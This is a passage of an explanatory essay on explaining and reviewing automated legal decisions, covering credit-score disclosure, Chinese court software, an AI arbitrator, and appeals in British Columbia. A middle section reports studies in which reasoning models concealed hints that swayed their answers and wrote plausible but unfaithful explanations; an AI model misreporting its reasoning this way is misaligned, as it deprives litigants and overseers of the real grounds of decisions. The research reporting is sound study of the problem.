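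Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that it didn't have to say more because of trade secrets. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which can't have helped her understand why it wasn't considered good enough for payments of 10 euros a month.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the explanation was inadequate, but the company disclosed nothing further and the city authorities refused to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. The next court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores, so that CK could check whether the company was telling the truth.

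In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand and use to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the Austrian court confirmed that the score the company sent her differed from the assessment that had led to the refusal, the company also had to explain why.

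The court also rejected Austria's general rule that trade secrets take priority. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This lets a reviewer check details that would be of no use to most applicants, while the applicant gets something short enough to read.

Explaining what would have changed the result can be very helpful, but it can also leave an error hidden. The shop could truthfully tell the washing machine buyer that it would have paid if she had reported the fault eight days earlier. She would find the mistake only if she knew the limit was 60 days and counted back from 2 May, which would take her to the day she ordered the machine.

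The other weakness is that people have to ask for an explanation. CK's dispute was over a phone contract, and she had to litigate for more than five years after her first court victory to find out what explanation the company owed her. A company that expects few people to do this won't feel much restraint when it designs its scoring system. The court's ruling also concerned decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may argue that the right doesn't apply once an employee has approved the result.

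### Reasons written by a language model

An explanation can convince the reader without reflecting the reasoning that produced the decision. Researchers call the first quality plausibility and the second faithfulness, a distinction that *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits to Jacovi and Goldberg. An expert can check a credit score by running the formula again, but a language model has no such formula, and it easily writes plausible reasons.

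Some faults in those reasons are easy to find. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Examiners noted that written decisions by the most advanced models, such as GPT-4.1, could look professional to a non-expert. But the models also cited legal provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and in any case a lawyer can look up a citation. It is much harder to find out that a model's reasons left out the factor that decided the case.

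In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested for such omissions in two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. As *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes, the researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the model had mentioned the hint. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a reader who trusted longer explanations more would often have been misled.

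Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for 41,832 runs in total. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. In the 10,276 cases used for the main results, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, and the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

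These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A different way of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement also raised Young's overall figure to 82.6%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and their indirect tests can give conflicting results.

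For courts, the rate for each type of hint may matter more than the average. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a professor's opinion in only 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. An AI judge will often receive an expert's report or an earlier ruling in the same case. It may be right to rely on them, but the losing side can't challenge an expert's opinion if the reasons never mention it.

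Which text the parties can read also matters. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap. A court that published only the final answer would publish the less candid text, so it should at least keep the thinking text for a reviewer.

Checking whether the decisions are correct doesn't show whether the stated reasons produced them. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which deals with medical questions, points out that a model can give the right answer while citing concepts that didn't produce it. Such a model could do well on past cases and then fail when its real grounds and its stated ones support different decisions.

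Reasons that don't reflect how a model reached its decision still have some value. If a model cites a time limit to refuse a claim and gets the dates wrong, the claimant can win on appeal by correcting the dates, whatever else influenced the model. A reviewer can also check whether the stated facts and rule support the result. But neither the claimant nor the reviewer will discover an influence that the model left out, and having to give reasons does little to restrain a model that can write good ones for either side.

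### The comparison with human judges

An obvious reply is that judges do this too. A judge may reach a conclusion by instinct and look for legal arguments afterwards, and *Silicon Formalism* (2026) suggests that judges often don't give their real reasons in their opinions. An earlier study described in *Judge AI* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence. Spamann and Klöhn asked judges to explain their decisions in a short paragraph, and found three whose reasoning didn't match their decision. Similarly, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research on language models that settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if they were still undecided.

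The reply is a good argument against holding machines to a standard that no judge meets. But writing an opinion can change a judge's mind. A judge who can't find a respectable argument for their first instinct can decide the other way, and colleagues on a panel may refuse to sign a weak opinion. A system that fixes the result before a model writes the justification removes this chance to reconsider. Its designers could restore it by having a second model or a person try to reach the result from the stated reasons alone, and reopening the case if they can't.

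One judge's private prejudice affects the cases in that judge's court, and another judge may have the opposite prejudice. If a court system uses the same AI model everywhere, an unstated influence can push thousands of cases in the same direction, even though the reasons given in each case look fine on their own.

One advantage of software over a human judge is that a tester can easily make it decide a case again with one fact changed. A human judge would remember the first decision. Such a test could reveal the secret rule about earlier claims in the washing machine buyer's case. The tester would resubmit her claim and change only her history with the shop. If the refund went through, the time limit in her letter was not the reason for the refusal.

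## Human judges who sign or override machine output

Human sign-off is a much more common safeguard than rerunning a claim with one fact changed, which requires access to the software. But if an employee had only glanced at the washing machine buyer's refusal letter before clicking "approve", the buyer would still have lost, and the shop could truthfully have told her that a person had made the decision.

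Chinese courts, the American Arbitration Association and two large Californian courts all rely on a person to sign off on machine output. Their promises that a person decides are much easier to find than information on how often that person changes anything.

### The avatar in Hangzhou

China also has a robot judge story, which comes partly from a 2019 press visit to the Hangzhou Internet Court. The court hears disputes over online sales, copyright and similar matters. The report by the news agency AFP, which Courthouse News published as *Chinese Digital Courts*, opens with the words "Artificial-intelligence judges". Officials showed reporters a pretrial meeting by video, in which a black-robed figure on screen asked whether the defendant objected to the nature of the plaintiff's blockchain evidence.

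Unlike Estonia's robot judge, this avatar was real. It asked the parties procedural questions that a clerk could have read from a checklist, and officials said that human judges monitored the proceedings and made the major rulings. But a litigant who answers "no objection" may find it hard to challenge the evidence later, so a judge who leaves such questions to an avatar still has to notice when someone hasn't understood them.

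In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI for all Chinese courts. Under the guidance, AI "shall not make judicial decisions substituting for the judge in any case", however far the technology advances, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). The guidance is a policy guideline, not an enforceable regulation. On 9 March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the National People's Congress that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin Global's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported.

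Under this rule, the parties know who is responsible for a bad judgment, but not whether the judge worked out the sentence or took it from the machine's output.

### How the software compares cases

The basic function is similar-case recommendation, in which software searches past judgments for similar cases. In a drunk-driving case, for example, the judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the amount of damage, and the software displays the average sentence in similar cases. The judge is free to disregard that average.

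Shanghai's High People's Court and the company iFlyTek built a broader tool, the 206 System, for criminal cases. More than 400 court, prosecution and police officials advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards to encode. The software first checks that the file contains each required piece of evidence. It then analyses the facts, identifies the legal issues and applicable laws, and looks for similar cases. Finally, it recommends a sentence based on patterns in the circumstances and punishments of past cases. Wu and Lin write in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that the system considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victims have forgiven the suspect.

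The evidence check is the simplest part, since software can easily detect that a file lacks a witness statement. A Shanghai police officer said in a 2019 press report that the software made it impossible for police to create false evidence. It's hard to see how a completeness check could do that, because a fabricated statement would also pass it.

The High People's Court of Jiangsu province added a "deviation warning" for judgments that depart from past decisions in similar cases. The platform predicts a sentence from the case file and warns the judge if the actual sentence differs from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold.

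Suppose the software predicts 20 months and the threshold is 30%. The judge can choose anything from 14 to 26 months without a warning. At 27 months the warning appears, whether she has made a mistake or has read about an injury that the software failed to extract from the file. If the prediction is wrong, a judge who follows it gets no warning.

These alerts may also be meant for the court leaders who supervise judges. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 guidance lists deviation warnings under judicial management, alongside corruption prevention and the inspection of irregularities. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that China's "smart courts" are partly a means of supervising judges. Front-line judges there have traditionally reported difficult cases to senior colleagues, who also take political considerations into account. Papagianneas examined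 supervision platforms in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin and concluded that automation helps court leaders find the cases that call for their intervention. The evidence came mainly from the courts' own reports, so it shows much more about what officials want the platforms to do than about how judges react to them.

### Does AI have a role in every Chinese verdict?

*China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* (Chen, 2022) reported that, according to the Supreme People's Court, AI had a role in every verdict. The source was Xu Jianfeng, director of the court's information centre, who wrote that the system now connected to every working judge's desk. In a stronger version of the story, judges must consult the AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they reject its advice.

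Both versions are doubtful as descriptions of the whole country. A judge can have access to the system without using it. In its guidance from the end of that year, the court set 2025 as the date by which all courts should be using AI, which suggests that AI did not yet have a part in every verdict. The court also affirmed the user's right to decide. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that courts differ in their equipment and describes judges as free to ignore recommended sentences. Some courts may still have independently required judges to explain departures from the recommendations.

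Wu and Lin offer better evidence of what happens in practice, because they did fieldwork and obtained data from Shanghai's prosecution service. Prosecutors there recommend sentences to judges. Judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of the others. Cases with AI support also took 23% less time.

The software may have helped prosecutors propose better sentences. But prosecutors may also have used it more in routine cases, where judges would have agreed with them anyway. The 206 System also gives sentencing recommendations to judges, so the two may agree because they have seen the same number, in which case the judge's approval is hardly an independent check.

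Wu and Lin report that prosecutors found it very hard to depart from a recommendation once they had seen it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The recommendation can also affect a case before it reaches a judge. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure that offers leniency for a guilty plea, and prosecutors may show defendants the predicted sentence while negotiating. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that anyone is using it.

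### Making disagreement expensive

A judge who gives a drunk driver three times the usual sentence ought to say why. A duty to explain departures from the machine's output therefore seems like a good safeguard, whether or not any Chinese court imposes one, but it becomes a problem if judges don't also have to explain their decisions when they agree with the machine.

Suppose a judge decides ten cases a day and disagrees with the software's recommended sentence in three. Each departure requires a 30-minute memo, while agreement takes one click, so following her own view would take an extra hour and a half every day. If two of the disagreements are about only a month or so in prison, she will be tempted to accept the recommendation in those cases and write one memo. If she does, the court's records will show 90% agreement, although she agreed in only 70% of cases. If the developers later retrain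 the software on her judgments, the training data will include two sentences a day that she thought were wrong.

The pressure is greater if her superiors read the memos. If she accepts a recommendation that turns out badly, she can partly blame the software, but if she departs from one, the blame is all hers. Wu and Lin list this shifting of blame among their main concerns about the 206 System.

A court could ask for a short explanation in every case, but judges would probably soon settle on a stock sentence for agreeing. Wu and Lin's suggestion that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI is better, especially if they have to write that opinion down. They then have to do the same reading whether or not they end up agreeing, and the court can later check how often the recommendation changed their minds.

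### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system in which a person approves an entire draft decision. The service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it; otherwise, the case goes through ordinary arbitration. According to *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, the association trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards, then refined it with examples labelled by experts.

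The parties upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises these, and the parties can correct the summaries. It then summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, analyses each issue and takes the arbitrator's comments. Finally, it drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

Showing the parties the summaries improves on ordinary practice. A builder who sees that the AI has left out an invoice can say so before anyone decides the case, whereas if a human arbitrator overlooks one, the parties usually find out only from the award, if at all. But according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

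The same page advertises cost savings of 35% or more and cases that finish 20–25% faster. It doesn't give the number of cases or how often arbitrators change the draft. The speed figure is also hard to reconcile with the association's projection that a case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That projection implies a reduction of at least 25%, or about 44% between the midpoints.

Some of the best information about the review step comes from the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, which list software fixes. The association fixed a fault that had let arbitrators move on to the sums awarded before they had completed the required feedback on the key issues. Another fault had let the tool use its analysis of an issue in working out the award before that analysis was complete. A third had made a binding award the default when somebody filed a case, and users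 now have to choose. The association also warned that a page of case highlights might still wrongly indicate that a claimant had submitted no position statement, and it asked users who saw this to get in touch so that it could confirm that the arbitrator had everything.

The association deserves some credit for publishing the list, since most courts don't publish their software faults. But the first fault listed was in the human safeguard. For a time, the software didn't enforce the association's requirement that arbitrators comment on the issues. Only the association's logs could show how many arbitrators skipped this step.

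Courts have said little about the service so far. In May 2026, law firm KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) described the enforceability of its awards as largely untested. In an earlier lawsuit, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the claimant accused an arbitrator from the same association of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024. A federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without deciding whether such use would be improper. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that California's Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

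### An award annulled in Quebec

A Canadian court did reach the question in April 2026, in a case involving a different AI tool. A provider of adult accommodation and its association had claimed about C$1.2 million from Quebec's public health authority. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because they had missed the contract's 90-day deadline. None of the legal authorities cited in his award existed. The judge inferred that Jeanniot had improperly delegated his decision, annulled the award and ordered the parties to appoint another arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

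Jeanniot gave a different account to the Global Arbitration Review. He said that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he failed to check. If so, the tool supplied false reasons for a decision he had already made.

The court held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own reasoned decision, and that decision-makers who use AI have stricter duties than lawyers who use it. But it didn't ban AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the award might have survived if Jeanniot had verified the authorities or if the false ones had been peripheral.

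The losing side could prove its point because anyone can look up a citation. If the AI had written the whole award and cited real cases, an arbitrator could have signed it unread and left no obvious trace. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell. In England, according to Mayer Brown, a party challenging an award for this kind of irregularity must also show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without it. That is hard to show for a party that has never seen the draft.

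Suing the judge is unlikely to help either. In August 2026, a federal judge in Nevada dismissed a lawsuit alleging that a state judge had relied wholly on AI for a ruling, because the state judge was immune even if the allegation was true. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out in Reason that litigants can still raise such objections on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

### Judges' assistants in California

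People in arbitration know about the AI because they have to agree to it, but litigants in California may not know when a court uses it. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes how courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are piloting Learned Hand, a tool that combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summaries of motions and help with tentative rulings, which judges may later revise. In Riverside, seven attorneys have access and use it mainly for research memos.

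Both courts require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who rewrites one paragraph of a ten-page AI draft doesn't have to disclose the AI's role. Neither court would tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew about the tests. The Los Angeles court said it was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, but its contract also allows tests on live cases. China's 2022 guidance doesn't specify whether courts must tell the parties when they use AI.

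Testing the tool on old motions is a sensible start, because the court can compare the tool's answers with the judge's without risk to anyone. But it can't show how the judge would have ruled after reading the tool's answer. In KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), the county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, raised the worry that the tool could sway judges, and pointed out that a human clerk's tentative ruling can too. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that courts might "get stuck to that initial analysis".

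The tool could be used in cases with much higher stakes, since the Los Angeles contract allows the court to use it for motions to exclude evidence from criminal trials and for petitions from people already convicted. The court says it won't extend the pilot beyond civil cases until its leaders are comfortable. It has described its standards only in general terms, such as accurate research and neutral writing, and Learned Hand had not published the results of its own tests for bias and accuracy.

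### Studies of judges who receive advice

Lawyers often warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Gorer (2026) fears in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators could become reviewers of software output and gradually stop reasoning independently. The research on judges is less alarming, although most of it concerns much simpler advice.

Many American courts use formulas that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that these risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

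| Type of study | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised field trial | Gave judges a risk assessment in some pretrial cases but not others (1,891 in all) | Judges followed 70% of the recommendations, with no significant change in errors |
| Meta-analysis | Pooled 22 observational studies | The odds of incarceration fell by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15% |
| Laboratory experiment | Showed participants an algorithm's prediction | Participants changed their own prediction in 7% of cases |
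| Laboratory experiment | Compared participants with and without advice | Advice improved accuracy, but the algorithm alone did better |

The field trial provides the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned which cases came with a risk assessment. *Man and Machine* and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) both describe it as the first of its kind. In many cases, judges would have made the recommended decision without seeing the assessment, so measuring its influence means subtracting those cases from the 70% agreement rate.

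The reductions in the meta-analysis look larger than the "small reductions" Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. If half of defendants had been going to jail, a 37% fall in the odds would lower that share to 39%. But more than half of the pooled studies had a serious risk of bias, so other changes in the courts may account for some of the fall.

Judges are sometimes right to ignore the algorithm. An analysis of the field trial found that the algorithm alone would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did, and would have imposed cash bail too harshly. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which were a poor guide to how those people would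 behave. In Virginia, departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for black defendants. A court can't tell from its override rate alone which of these effects its judges' overrides are having.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges had come to rely on risk scores as a shortcut, and in Virginia the scores lost influence over time. That is reassuring about scores, but it may not hold for drafts, because a judge who rejects a draft has to write a new one, while ignoring a score adds no work. Their review also excludes tools that generate documents, so it can't show how people treat a complete award from the AI arbitrator or a tentative ruling from Learned Hand.

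Some evidence suggests that judges may rely too heavily on drafts. Experiments with written scenarios have found that professional judges are susceptible to anchoring. An older study of bail, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Outside the courts, Michigan's fraud findings were still wrong 44% of the time when staff had some part in them.

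### What a sign-off log would have to record

Suppose an arbitrator reviews 1,000 AI drafts and changes the outcome in ten. The edit rate is 1% in both columns of this table, but the consequences for the parties are very different.

| | Careful arbitrator, good drafts | Inattentive arbitrator, poor drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with the wrong outcome | 11 | 100 |
| Wrong outcomes corrected | 10 | 10 |
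| Wrong awards issued | 1 | 90 |
| Caught, if testers plant 100 similar errors | About 90 | About 10 |

The last row suggests a way to tell these situations apart. Testers can insert known errors into practice files, such as a missed payment or a deadline counted from the wrong date, and record how many the arbitrator catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly. The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, and the arbitrator must not be able to recognise a practice file.

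Another test would measure how much the draft influences the arbitrator. In a random tenth of cases, the software would withhold its draft until the arbitrator had decided. If she reached the same outcome as the withheld draft in 80% of those cases, but signed 98% of the drafts she could see, the drafts would be changing the outcome in about 18 cases out of 100. Experienced colleagues could then review the disagreements, without knowing which answer came from the machine, to judge whether the drafts improved her decisions.

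For ordinary cases, the log would need at least:

- the arbitrator's provisional outcome and main reason, saved before she sees the draft;
- the exact draft, the version of the model and the documents it received;
- which exhibits she opened, and when;
- each change she made, with changes to the outcome or the sum kept separate from changes to the wording;
- any analysis she asked the software to regenerate, including the versions she discarded.

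None of this proves that she thought about the case, since she can leave an exhibit open without reading it or type a provisional view in five seconds. But a log would at least show if she had never opened the contract, and so couldn't have checked a draft against it. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they use AI, partly for their own protection. Such a record could have helped settle whether Jeanniot wrote his award before he turned to the AI.

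Superiors can use detailed logs to monitor how judges think. Papagianneas describes Chinese court leaders gaining this kind of oversight. The Quebec court relied partly on an arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret. One compromise would be to seal each case's log and let a reviewing court open it only when a party has shown good grounds. Courts and arbitration services could still publish their totals, including how many planted errors their reviewers caught.

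## Appeals and the correction of errors

A party must challenge a decision before a reviewing court will open a sealed log, and most people who lose never bring a challenge. A successful appeal may lead to a different result, a new hearing, or a ruling on how to read the law in later cases. Appeals are much less useful for measuring how often a court is wrong, because they don't cover the decisions that people accept, whether out of agreement, ignorance or exhaustion.

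### Two courts with the same appeal record

Suppose two courts each decide 10,000 cases. Court A gets 2,000 wrong, but its litigants seldom notice a mistake or can't afford to fight it, so they appeal against only 5% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the correct ones. Court B gets 200 wrong, and its litigants appeal against half of those and about 0.8% of the correct ones. Assume for simplicity that the appeal judges are always right.

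| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 200 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Reversals | 100 | 100 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 56% | 56% |
| Wrong decisions that nobody corrects | 1,900 | 100 |

In both courts, appeal judges overturn 56% of the cases they see, which amounts to 1% of all decisions. These rates are the same even though Court A makes ten times as many mistakes as Court B and leaves nineteen times as many uncorrected. An auditor could tell the courts apart by rechecking 200 randomly chosen unappealed decisions from each, and should find about 39 errors in Court A's sample and two in Court B's.

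Giving better reasons can also make a court look worse. Suppose Court A starts giving the kind of reasons that let the washing machine buyer find the counting error, and people now appeal against 10% of its wrong decisions. Reversals double to 200 and the success rate of appeals rises to 71%, although the judges make no more mistakes than before. A court judged by its reversal rate therefore has a reason to keep its explanations vague.

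### 33 petitions in British Columbia

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made 1,598 final decisions in 2024/25. In the same year, people filed 33 petitions for judicial review, in which the province's Supreme Court checks a tribunal's decision and procedure without retrying the case. That is about 2% of the number of final decisions, though some petitions may concern decisions that were made the previous year or weren't final. This rate doesn't show how often the tribunal is wrong, since it would be consistent with an error rate of 1% or 20%.

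Petitioners have 60 days to file and must pay court fees, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal tells them that a court will generally intervene only for serious errors or unfairness. For most small claims, a petition can't be worth the money. For example, if a petition costs 1,500 dollars in fees and lost work, and the petitioner has an even chance of getting the decision set aside and then an even chance of winning the new hearing, the overall chance of success is one in four. On a claim for 5,000 dollars, the tribunal's limit, that chance is worth 1,250 dollars, so even someone with a good complaint would do better to give up.

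The pattern of petitions fits this explanation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal reported 7 petitions and 67 decisions on vehicle injuries, where claims for damages can reach 50,000 dollars and lawyers take part more often. For small claims, it reported 18 petitions and 1,081 decisions. The petition rate was about six times higher for vehicle injuries, but that does not show that the tribunal decides those cases six times worse.

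Petitioners may also have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. Canadian Lawyer's *Yates v British Columbia (Civil Resolution Tribunal), 2026 BCSC 768* (2026) describes the case of Christopher Yates, who went to court without a lawyer while the tribunal was still considering his claim for accident benefits. Justice Lyster refused to step in before the tribunal had made a final decision, and ordered Yates to pay the insurer's costs despite acknowledging his modest income. Meanwhile, after Yates complained by email, a tribunal manager discovered that staff had failed to give four of his documents to the member who had ruled on a medical examination. The member kept to her ruling but added two of the documents to the examiner's file. This partial correction will not appear in any count of reversals.

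### How wrong does a decision have to be?

A reviewing court may uphold a decision it would not have made itself. Since October 2021, British Columbia's courts have generally overturned the tribunal's findings in strata (condominium), society and cooperative disputes only if they are "patently unreasonable". Justice Matthews (2024) explains in *1028677 B.C. Ltd. v. The Owners, Strata Plan LMS 1083* that a decision can stand if some tenable line of analysis supports it, even if the judge does not find the tribunal's reasoning persuasive. For the tribunal's decisions more generally, Clicklaw's legal-help guide *Small Claims Appeals* gives correctness as the usual standard. Even then, a court will reverse a finding of fact only if it was unreasonable or had no evidence behind it.

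Many small disputes are about facts. Suppose a garage says that a customer approved a 900-dollar repair over the phone, the customer says she approved only 400 dollars, and the tribunal member believes the garage. On judicial review, a judge who found the customer more convincing would still have to let the decision stand, because the member had some basis for it. Surviving judicial review therefore doesn't show that a decision was correct.

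A reversal does not always prove that the earlier decision was mistaken. In the dispute over whether an inflatable hot tub was patio furniture, the tribunal decided that it was, partly because people could move it. The Supreme Court upheld that decision, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because the tub was made to hold water, which might drain out. Two of the three bodies thought the owners could keep their hot tub, but the Court of Appeal's view prevailed because it is the highest of the three.

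CBABC (2018), the provincial branch of the Canadian Bar Association, objected to a bill that would insulate the tribunal's decisions from appeal. It argued that people usually accept rougher justice from tribunals because the members are specialists, but that nobody can specialize in a wide range of civil claims. This argument is stronger for small claims, which range from oil leaks to sunrooms, than for strata disputes, in which members apply the same statute week after week. If Clicklaw's summary is right, the law partly reflects this difference, because courts defer to the tribunal on legal questions in strata disputes but usually decide them for themselves in other cases.

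Courts defer less to tribunals on procedure. They decide for themselves whether the tribunal acted fairly, and an unfair procedure is enough to overturn an otherwise reasonable decision.

### When losing parties could start again

Until mid-2022, people who lost a small claim at the tribunal could make the decision unenforceable by paying a fee and filing a notice of objection within 28 days. They didn't have to show that the tribunal had made a mistake. After an objection, anyone who still wanted a ruling had to take the claim to the Provincial Court for a new trial.

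The Provincial Court of British Columbia (2017) explained that its judges would not learn the tribunal's decision until the end of the trial. Objectors who did worse in court than at the tribunal could face a penalty of up to 20% of the tribunal's order. Hiding the tribunal's decision was a sensible precaution against anchoring. It also meant that comparing the two decisions in each dispute could have provided unusually good evidence of the tribunal's accuracy. But the tribunal's annual reports for 2019/20 and 2022/23 give the number of objections but not the outcomes of the trials.

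The change in 2022 shows how much the number of challenges depends on the route available. The table combines figures from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2022 2023* (2023) and the tribunal's latest report.

| Year to March | Final small-claims decisions | Notices of objection | Petitions for judicial review | Challenges per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,026 | 147 | 5 | 14.8 |
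| 2022 | 892 | 110 | 2 | 12.6 |
| 2023 | 883 | 54 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 966 | Route closed | 17 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 1,081 | Route closed | 18 | 1.7 |

The rate of challenges fell by almost 90% in four years. The tribunal's decisions can hardly have improved that much, so most of the people who would once have objected were probably still unhappy but had no affordable way to challenge a decision.

Not all of the old objections were signs of error, however. A business that had lost could cancel the order by paying a fee and hope that the customer was too tired to start again in court. Until 2019, even people who had ignored the tribunal's notices could object to the default decision. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2019/2020 Annual Report* (2020) lists 132 objections that year, equal to 15% of final small-claims decisions but only 2.6% of all the small claims that the tribunal completed. The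 tribunal fairly cited the 2.6% as evidence that it was freeing up capacity in the Provincial Court, but the figure would be a poor measure of satisfaction because most of those claims had ended without a contested decision.

The Government of British Columbia (2022) gave two reasons for ending the objection route. An objection could lead to a complete rehearing, and the tribunal's other kinds of cases already used judicial review, so using it here too would be more consistent. The *Attorney General Statutes Amendment Act, 2022* (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, 2022) kept the objection route for decisions that took effect before 1 July 2022 and closed it for later ones.

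Consistency alone is a weak reason for the change, since the government could also have achieved it by extending the right to a new trial. The objection to holding every trial twice is more serious. Scott Stanley, a lawyer quoted in *B.C. proposes amendments to small claims, child support legislation* (Burns, 2022), thought the change "probably makes good sense", although he would have preferred an appeal. He added that lawyers could hardly complain, because they had been largely unwilling to represent people in small claims.

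### A hearing that nobody requested

The judgment in which Justice Matthews explained patent unreasonableness is more important for its treatment of procedure. In November 2022, the tribunal ordered a company to undo alterations to its unit in a strata complex. The company relied on a 2015 letter in which the president of the strata council appeared to authorise the work. The president denied signing it and pointed out that it gave his surname as Openshaw instead of Owen-Jones. But two people, including the company's principal, Matthew Dosen, stated that they had watched the president sign it.

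One side was evidently giving a false account. The tribunal member read the unsworn written statements and believed the president. In effect, he found that Dosen had forged the letter, without hearing anyone answer questions.

The member had explained in a paragraph that he could weigh the documents properly and that the tribunal's duty to be quick and proportionate made an oral hearing unnecessary. The company told the court that one part of this paragraph also appeared in 280 tribunal decisions and another part in 220. Matthews found that the paragraph did not analyse the conflict in this case.

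The strata corporation replied that the company had never asked for a hearing, although the tribunal's rules directed parties to make such requests to the case manager. Matthews rejected that defence in April 2024. Because the law makes most parties represent themselves, tribunal members can't rely on them to ask for the right procedure. Members must be "active guardians of fair procedure" and consider for themselves whether an oral hearing is needed. The company had told the tribunal that the president was untrustworthy, which should have been enough to make it consider holding one.

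The evidence form had also caused trouble. The tribunal's order covered a mezzanine floor that already existed when the company bought the unit, as the strata corporation eventually conceded. The company had pointed this out in a column of the upload form that asked how each document supported its case. The strata corporation argued that comments there were not part of the company's submissions. Matthews disagreed because the column obviously invited people to explain their evidence. If a designer had programmed the system to send members only the "argument" box, nobody deciding the case would have seen the explanation.

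The ruling does not require an oral hearing whenever witnesses disagree. In *Downing*, a 2023 case about a water leak, the Court of Appeal had accepted that the tribunal may sometimes resolve conflicting evidence on paper. Matthews read that judgment as requiring members to weigh the advantages of a hearing against the loss of efficiency, and said a court would have to respect the choice of a member who had done so. A tribunal could therefore comply by holding more hearings or by better explaining its decisions not to hold them.

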